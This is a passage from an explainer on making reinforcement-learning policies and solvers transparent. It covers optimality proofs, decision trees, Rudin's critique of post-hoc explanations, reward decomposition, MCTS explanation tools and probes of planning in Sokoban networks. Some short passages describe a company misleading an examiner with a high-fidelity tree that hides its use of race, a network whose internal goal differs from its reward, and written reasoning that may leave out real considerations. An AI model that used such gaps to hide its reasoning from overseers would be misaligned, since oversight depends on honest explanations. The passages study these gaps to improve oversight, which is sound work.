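A proof of optimality for the original two-route problem, with 9 on the right, shows the difference. It assigns a value of 10 to the start and both states on the left, and a value of 9 to both states on the right. For each of the ten combinations of state and action, the immediate reward plus the value of the next state is no more than the value of the current state. No run from the start can therefore earn more than 10. Playing L, R, L earns 10, so it is optimal.

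This proof helps explain why L is the better first move, because it shows that R leads to a state worth only 9. It contains nothing about how the solver found the values, and a reader can verify it without knowing whether they came from value iteration, a linear program or a guess.

Limiting the size of the tree usually makes the proof much longer, because the solver has to rule out every other tree of that size by branch and bound. Vos and Verwer use Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, for this. Few users would learn much from a list of the branches it discarded. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a similar case in planning, where a certificate can prove that a problem has no solution. These certificates can be very complicated and are meant for designers and other programs, not end users.

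The proof also covers only the property the solver was given. On the 4×4 Frozenlake map, OMDT proves that no better tree of depth 2 exists, but that tree performs well below the best policy. This is like "always R" when the right route has a reward of 9. OMDT also often ran out of time before proving a tree optimal, and nothing in the tree shows this.

Even a policy that is provably optimal from the start can contain a rule that has no good reason behind it. Consider this list for the original two-route problem:

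*If side is right, L; else if step is 1, R; else L.*

The list earns 10, the maximum possible. L earns nothing on the right route, though a reader might conclude from the first rule that it is a good move there. The solver could have chosen either action for that route, because a player who follows the list from the start never goes right. OMDT's objective also ignores states that its policy doesn't reach, so its trees can contain similarly arbitrary actions. Knowing something about the solver helps here, because nothing in the rule itself shows that the action is arbitrary.

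### A chess player and a chess program

Some policies are unreadable even though the solver behind them is simple. Minimax, a classic method for chess programs, looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and picks the move with the least bad worst case. The method fits on a page, but nobody could write down what it would do in every position. A readable policy and a transparent solver can therefore occur separately or together:

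| | Solver is easy to understand | Solver is hard to understand |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy is easy to read** | Short list from value iteration | Small tree copied from a trained network |
| **Policy is hard to read** | Minimax chess program | Neural network trained with PPO |

People who study AI transparency disagree about which kind of understanding is more useful. One example in this debate compares how a human chess player and a minimax program would explain a move. The human, who has sent a queen deep into the opponent's side of the board, sees no forced win but wants to attack and plans to bring up a bishop next. The program's explanation is that it compared about 900,000 moves and replies, and that this move had the smallest worst-case loss under its scoring formula.

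Explanations of particular decisions are useful because they make specific mistakes easier to spot. A stronger player could read the human's answer and point out, for example, that the bishop will arrive too late. The program's answer is hard to dispute without repeating the search.

The case for understanding the method is that the program's answer is less likely to have been made up afterwards. It also applies to every position and suggests ways to improve the program, such as making it look further ahead. On this view, the human's answer is better for finding bad chess moves, while the program's is better for finding flaws in how a player thinks.

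The two sides disagree more sharply about advanced AI systems. Sceptics argue that simple methods are too slow to work on their own, so a practical system consists mostly of shortcuts. They say a full description would have to include all of these shortcuts and might be too long to use. They prefer explanations of individual decisions, which could reveal when an unusual input is making the system act strangely.

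People who favor understanding the method reply that shortcuts can have simple mathematical descriptions too, and that people need to understand only the systems they build. They also want to know before a system is used how it would behave in situations nobody can simulate, but an explanation of a single decision is available only after the situation has come up.

Like the minimax description, a decision list has the advantage of covering every position in advance. But a rule such as "if the queen can reach the seventh rank, move it there" leaves out both the human's plan and the program's comparison of alternatives. A critic can find a position where the rule gives a bad move, but can't tell from the rule what its designer or solver overlooked.

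### When the rules choose the actions

How much a hidden solver matters depends on whether it is still used when the system runs. If a decision tree has replaced the neural network it was copied from, the network can affect the system only through the tree. The network may have relied on an odd combination of features, but the tree's decisions depend only on the tests it contains. A reader can inspect those tests if there are few of them and their features have clear meanings.

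The objective still matters because it shaped the rules. The hypertension policy that stops a drug after a heart attack or stroke does so because the model includes a small penalty for the burden of taking the drug. The rule doesn't mention this burden, so a doctor reading it might assume that the drug becomes dangerous at that point. A doctor who knew about the penalty and thought it was set too high would have good grounds to reject the rule.

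The doctor objects to a number that went into the calculation, and the solver may have done the arithmetic perfectly. Seeing the reward function would therefore help the doctor more than a complete record of the solver's calculations. It should be shown in a form that separates the drug's benefit from its burden.

The solver matters again when someone updates the policy. Hatherley and colleagues point out that machine-learning methods can be very sensitive to small changes in the training data, including its order. A hospital that approved one set of rules therefore can't assume retraining will produce a similar set. It would have to read and test the new rules as carefully as the old ones.

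### When the rules only describe a black box

If the neural network keeps choosing the actions, the main danger is that it will do something the rules don't predict. Suppose a network plays the original two-route game optimally. "Always L" describes its moves with higher fidelity than "always R", but someone using "always L" to predict a run would expect the agent to earn nothing, when it actually earns 10.

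In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known criticism of such descriptions, arguing that a separate explanation of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere. If it matched the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

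Errors at this rate add up over a policy's run. If each of 20 predictions has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is only 12%.

Some decision trees, such as dtControl's, copy a policy exactly, but they don't undermine Rudin's argument. An exact tree that is short enough to read can control the system in place of the original policy, while one with 150,000 nodes is too large to explain much.

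Rudin also argues that a description can predict a black box accurately and still misrepresent how it works. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores. That model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race directly.

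The Pong example from the previous section shows how this could happen with a policy. Because the opponent's paddle follows the ball closely, a tree that used only that paddle's position might predict nearly all the moves of a network that used only the ball's. A reader of the tree would then draw the wrong conclusion about what the network responds to. Hiding the opponent's paddle would reveal the mistake, but comparing the tree's actions with the network's in ordinary games would hardly do so.

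Rudin also objects that an explanation gives people two models to troubleshoot instead of one. She recommends using a readable model from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal as a rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model has similar accuracy.

She also argues that the loss of accuracy is often small or zero. A list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff had a 1% chance of entering each of 130 answers wrongly, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

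Rudin limits this claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features. The results for MDPs are mixed. Small trees did nearly as well as unrestricted policies on most of Vos and Verwer's problems, but Kohler and colleagues found no simple policy that played Seaquest well enough.

### Replies to Rudin

Several philosophers accept that these explanations are inaccurate but think they can still be useful. *SIDEs* (2024) compares them with idealisations in science, where researchers deliberately distort a theory or model to make it useful. For example, a physicist may ignore friction and still learn something true about motion. On this view, researchers should work out which distortions help people understand a system and which deceive them.

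Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation needn't follow a system's internal logic for people to judge whether a decision is justified. In many cases, it is enough that the explanation resembles how people explain actions by citing intentions and lets users track the system's behaviour. Tracking behaviour is a demanding requirement for a policy. In McCarthy and colleagues' lava grid, the agent almost always followed "lava ahead: turn" but often departed from "wall ahead: turn". By Zerilli's standard, the first rule might be good enough, but the second would not.

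*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that an explanation of a single decision can reveal details that a description of the whole model would miss. People may read too much into such explanations, but they can do the same with human experts' explanations. The paper recommends testing and improving the methods instead of abandoning them.

Hatherley and colleagues add evidence from experiments. In one, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its output. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its input changed.

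They also acknowledge that explanations sometimes made people rely on a system too much, and that some teams did worse with explanations than without them. People reported similar levels of trust whether the explanations were genuine or contained no real information. One method gave reassuring explanations for untrained models.

This evidence shows that an inaccurate explanation can help, but not that a particular one will. Most of it comes from single judgements, such as reading an X-ray, where one wrong prediction doesn't affect the next case. Before relying on a rule-based description of a policy, a user would want to know how often the policy follows each rule in the states it visits. They would also want tests in changed environments, because features that normally vary together can hide a mistake. The same applies to rules in a language model's prompt, since the model can depart from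 them.

These defences also work best when the person giving the explanation wants it to be accurate. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concludes that when the owner of a black box and an outside examiner have opposing interests, explanations given after the fact are unlikely to provide the accountability people want from them. Suppose two trees match a company's network equally well, but only one tests for race. The company could show the examiner the other tree and truthfully report its high fidelity. The examiner would have to test the network itself to find out what it responds to.

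## Can the solver's own reasoning be made transparent?

A rule list shows what a policy does, but not why its actions are good or how the solver found them. For value iteration on the two-route example, printing the values from all four sweeps would explain both, because anyone could follow the arithmetic. This is impractical for larger problems. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) describes an MDP for recommending university courses that has 117.4 million states and 21 actions. A single sweep of ordinary value iteration would produce up to 2.5 billion Q-values. Solvers that group states, such as structured policy iteration, need fewer numbers, but often still too many to read. Researchers have therefore looked for short extracts that explain a decision accurately, and what they can extract depends on the kind of solver.

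### The fewest reasons that prove an action best

Khan and colleagues use the fact that an action's value is a sum over outcomes. Each outcome contributes its reward multiplied by the number of times the agent can expect to reach it:

Q(s, a) = Σ (expected visits) · (reward)

The expected visits are discounted, like the visit counts in OMDT. A minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of terms from this sum that is enough to show the recommended action is best, even if every omitted outcome had the lowest possible reward.

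Suppose a program compares two sets of courses, A and B. Finishing the degree on time earns 100 points, and meeting a breadth requirement earns 20.

| Courses | Chance of finishing on time | Chance of meeting breadth requirement | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 80 + 10 = 90 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 60 + 18 = 78 |

The chance of finishing on time is enough to justify A. It contributes 80 points, so A would beat B's total of 78 even if the student never met the breadth requirement. If B's chance of finishing on time were 0.65, B would be worth 83 points, and the explanation for A would also need to include the breadth requirement.

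The program inserts the terms into sentence templates. For example, it recommends a pair of computer science courses because they are likely to lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". The program uses "higher" only if the figure is at least twice the next highest, so the wording doesn't distinguish a lead of 0.86 to 0.50 from a lead of 0.86 to 0.85.

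Explanations needed only one or two terms in all 182 course-selection states that Khan and colleagues tried. In a second problem, where a system prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands, explanations for 382 states needed between two and six of a possible 19 terms. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

Khan and colleagues also showed 37 students three of the program's explanations each. The students said they could understand the explanation without further information 59% of the time, and believed it was accurate 76% of the time. They initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of them. This shows that the explanations can persuade people, but the study didn't measure whether the students made better choices.

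Some students asked for the figures for other actions, with good reason. In the example above, a reader who sees only the 80 points for A can't tell whether A is better than B, which is worth 78. Khan and colleagues later extended the program to show the same terms for an alternative that the student prefers.

These explanations describe why an action is good, given the model, but not how the solver found it.

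### Splitting a Q-value by source of reward

A doctor can't tell from the hypertension policy or a single Q-value that treatment burden is the reason for stopping a drug after a stroke. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposes dividing the reward into named types and learning a separate Q-value for each. These separate values add up to the ordinary Q-value.

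With invented numbers, the result for the drug might look like this:

| Action after a stroke | Health | Burden of treatment | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the drug | 6.02 | −0.03 | 5.99 |
| Stop the drug | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |

Stopping scores 0.01 higher than continuing overall, because the drug's predicted health benefit is 0.02 and its burden is 0.03. A doctor who thinks the burden should count half as much can see from these two numbers that continuing would then be better, as long as later treatment stayed the same.

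A reward with many types produces a long list of pros and cons, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it. Suppose that a program landing a spacecraft prefers firing the engine to doing nothing, for these reasons:

| Reward type | Advantage of firing the engine |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a crash | +60 |
| Lower speed | +30 |
| Better angle | +5 |
| Distance from the landing pad | −5 |
| Fuel | −65 |
| Total | +25 |

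The disadvantages add up to 70. Avoiding a crash is worth only 60, but avoiding a crash and lowering the speed are worth 90 together, so the explanation gives both advantages. It then gives just enough disadvantages to show why both are needed. Fuel alone counts for 65, which is more than 60, so the explanation can leave out the angle and the distance.

Khan and colleagues' method assumes the worst case for everything an explanation leaves out. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the agent's actual estimates, which they say makes their explanations shorter.

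The separate Q-values are easy to get wrong. An earlier method, HRA, learns each one as if the agent would maximise that type of reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it on a grid with a treasure worth 15 and some gold worth 10. From the square below the treasure, the agent should move up, which collects the treasure and ends the run, but the HRA agent walked into a wall until time ran out.

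The separate Q-values showed why the agent kept walking into the wall. The treasure estimate was based on the agent taking the treasure next, while the gold estimate was based on it going to get the gold. Walking into the wall therefore seemed to keep both rewards available, but moving up meant giving up the gold, so the agent always preferred to wait.

Their own method updates every part on the assumption that the agent's next action will be the one with the highest total. After a step from s to s′, it moves the Q-value for reward type c towards

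r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of that type and a⁺ is the action with the highest total Q-value in s′. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that this converges to the correct parts when a table stores the values. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, though on the treasure grid a simple network came close to the correct values.

Splitting the reward also exposed faults in training. In a spacecraft-landing task, HRA learned large positive Q-values for penalties, which can only be negative. The researchers traced this to small errors early in training that later updates amplified. Other agents landed safely, but their choices depended almost entirely on bonuses that programmers had added to guide learning, such as one for approaching the pad, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. A rule list copied from one of these agents would show when it fires the engine, but not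 which reward was responsible.

Milani, Topin and colleagues point out in an earlier survey, also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, that a developer can know the parts of a Q-value without knowing how to correct them. They suggest combining reward decomposition with methods that identify which training experiences influenced each estimate.

### Explaining a search that runs before every move

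Some solvers run again before each decision, so explaining the decision means explaining the search. The best-known example is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four steps:

1. Start from the current state and move down the tree, choosing the action with the highest score each time.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new state.
3. Simulate the rest of the run from there, often with random moves, to estimate the return.
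4. Update the averages and visit counts along the path.

In the standard version, the score is

average return + c · √(ln N / n)

N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c controls how much the search explores. The search tries actions with poor results only a few more times, so its estimates of their value are rough.

Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, explain why the tree built by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is hard to interpret. It can contain thousands of simulated futures, and running the search again on the same problem may produce a different tree and a different action. The model alone can justify an optimal action, but MCTS usually has to stop before it finds one. An explanation therefore also has to cover how thoroughly the search examined each action, because a rejected action might be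 bad or might just have done poorly by chance in its first few simulations.

One solution is to use a search simple enough for a person to follow, such as a chess search that looks two moves ahead and counts pieces. To avoid weakening the search, Baier and Kaisers keep the full version and explain it by selecting a few branches and summarising what happens in each.

Their prototype does this for two board games. If the user asks why it didn't choose another move, it shows the most likely continuation after the chosen move and after the alternative, and compares the results, such as how often each piece gets captured. The user can also explore the search tree down to positions where only a few simulations support each estimate. The summaries rely on features that the researchers chose for each game.

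### Asking questions about the search tree

An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, built a similar tool for dispatchers who assign passengers to shared vehicles. A dispatcher fills in a question template, and the program translates it into computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures. For example, "Will the passenger arrive on time?" becomes

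AG (estimated arrival ≤ requested arrival + allowed delay)

AG means "in every state on every branch". The program checks the formula against the search tree and reports any violations. In one example, the search simulated about 150 futures, and the vehicle missed the desired drop-off time in about 10% of them, by 19 to 27 minutes.

If the dispatcher asks why the search didn't choose another vehicle, the program checks whether that vehicle would break a fixed limit, such as its number of seats, and then compares travel times. If the search barely explored that option, the program can extend the search tree before answering. The extra search helps the dispatcher judge whether the other vehicle would have been better, but it can't explain the original choice, which the solver made without that information.

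In a survey of 82 people, these explanations scored higher than a map of the vehicles or a picture of the search tree on understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the algorithm's reliability. The survey didn't test whether people could use the explanations to spot a bad assignment.

A later system lets people ask questions in their own words. In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model sorts each question about a decision into one of 26 types and writes the logical formula. An ordinary program evaluates the formula on the tree, and a language model puts the result into words. An automatic checker compared the answers to 620 questions with reference answers. These are the percentages that it judged factually consistent on a single attempt:

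| Language model | Alone | With logic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 25.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT | 42.3% | 72.1% |

The logic helped a lot, but more than a quarter of the answers still failed. The checker may have wrongly failed some of them, because it was designed for summaries of text.

Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, removed the logic because experts have to adapt it to every new problem. Their language model, Llama 3.3, identifies the topic of each question and writes an answer from the recorded statistics. They tested it on 21 questions about Frozenlake, the game with slippery ice. It identified the right state for 20 questions but the right action for only 15. To check whether the tree contained enough evidence, the researchers used hand-written rules rather than the language model, and the rules gave the right result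 every time. Fifteen of the final answers mentioned all the evidence the researchers had looked for.

An explanation can mention the evidence and still use it incorrectly. In Lu and colleagues' example, the user asks why the agent moved left. The answer correctly says that left had the highest average return, −0.733, compared with −0.761 for right and −0.789 for down. It then says that the search rejected down because of its high risk, 34.1%, but a few lines later it gives the risk of down as 78.4% and the risk of left as 58.4%. If 34.1% were correct, down would be safer than left. The answer also never mentions moving up.

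The earlier *Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* warns that this kind of explanation can sound plausible and increase trust without reflecting how the agent decided. When logic is used, a program computes the evidence and the language model can go wrong only in reporting it, whereas without logic the model also has to find the right evidence.

### Plans inside a neural network

A neural network leaves no search tree to inspect. If it plans ahead, the plan exists only as numbers inside it. The most detailed evidence of this comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

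Two groups studied DRC, a type of network that learned to play through reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game. It runs its three layers three times before each move, and its memory holds a set of numbers for each square of the board. It solves more puzzles when it gets extra time before its first move, which suggests that it plans, but there could be other reasons.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for the square, and they did far better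 than probes that received the board itself.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. As the network computed, Bush and colleagues saw these paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. The network replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate.

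A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour would change too. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's memory so that the short route read as "never" and the long route as the planned one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route:

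| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random changes were equally large, but their success rates varied widely. The decoded plan clearly influences the agent, although changing a box's route failed in at least a fifth of cases.

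### How the network builds its plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar network in more detail and read its plan without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. The researchers inspected them all and found 59 that hold parts of the plan. For example, a high number for a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent plans to push a box on that square to the right.

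Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%. By editing the channels for box movements, the researchers made the agent take a different action that they had chosen 86.3% of the time.

They then worked out from the network's weights how it builds a plan:

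1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. It extends each piece one square at a time, preferring to go straight and turning if it can't.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by changing the network's weights. When they removed the connections responsible for suppression, two rival plans stayed active at once. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong let it solve a 40-by-40 puzzle.

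This work also showed how the network comes to prefer short routes. The plan channels don't record the length of a path. The agent usually takes the short route because that route's two ends meet first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step in training, so saving steps is a correct reason for taking the short route, but it isn't how the network makes the choice. The network's internal goal can therefore differ from the reward it was trained on, which someone who reads only the reward function would miss.

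Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account of the network as partial, and they couldn't find a clear meaning for 21 of its 96 channels. They analysed one network closely and found the same main mechanisms in four others that they trained separately. Their account covers how the trained network plans, but not how training produced its weights.

It's also unclear how far the results extend beyond Sokoban. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network that plays a small version of *Pac-Man* and in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, but say it's still an open question whether general-purpose networks learn to plan in general environments. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) found signs that a chess network considers future moves, but Bush and colleagues note that the study didn't investigate whether the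 network can plan in a wider sense.

### Written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, but this doesn't by itself make the solver transparent, because the computation that produces the text stays inside the network. The model may also have used considerations that don't appear in the text. Bush and colleagues compare the way DRC revises its plans with the way DeepSeek-R1, a language model, corrects itself in its written reasoning. They could test DRC's plans by changing the numbers inside the network, whereas reading a written correction doesn't show what caused it. Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents that appear to reason are pursuing a goal internally.

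### What these methods add to a rule list

A rule list covers every state in advance, whereas most of these methods explain one decision at a time:

| Method | What a reader learns | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | Which action the policy takes | Every state |
| Minimal sufficient explanation | Which outcomes make an action the best | One state |
| Reward decomposition | Which rewards favour one action over another | Two actions in one state |
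| Questions about a search tree | Which futures the search simulated, and how often | One run of the search |
| Probes and plan channels | Which moves the network is preparing | One position at a time |
| Analysis of weights | How the network builds its plans | All positions, but only part of the network |
| Written reasoning | What the model wrote before acting | One decision, in part |

A short rule list shows someone deciding whether to approve a policy as much about its behaviour as thousands of individual explanations would. But it doesn't show which rules have a good reason behind them. For example, one optimal list for the two-route problem began with the arbitrary rule "if side is right, L". Printing the Q-values next to that rule, 0 for L and 9 for R, would make the flaw obvious.

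The same could work for any rule-based policy whose solver computes Q-values. Splitting the Q-values by type of reward would also show what each rule trades off. This is harder for a rule that covers many states. Continuing a drug might be best for one patient because it prevents strokes and for another because the alternatives are more burdensome, and averaging over both patients would hide the difference.
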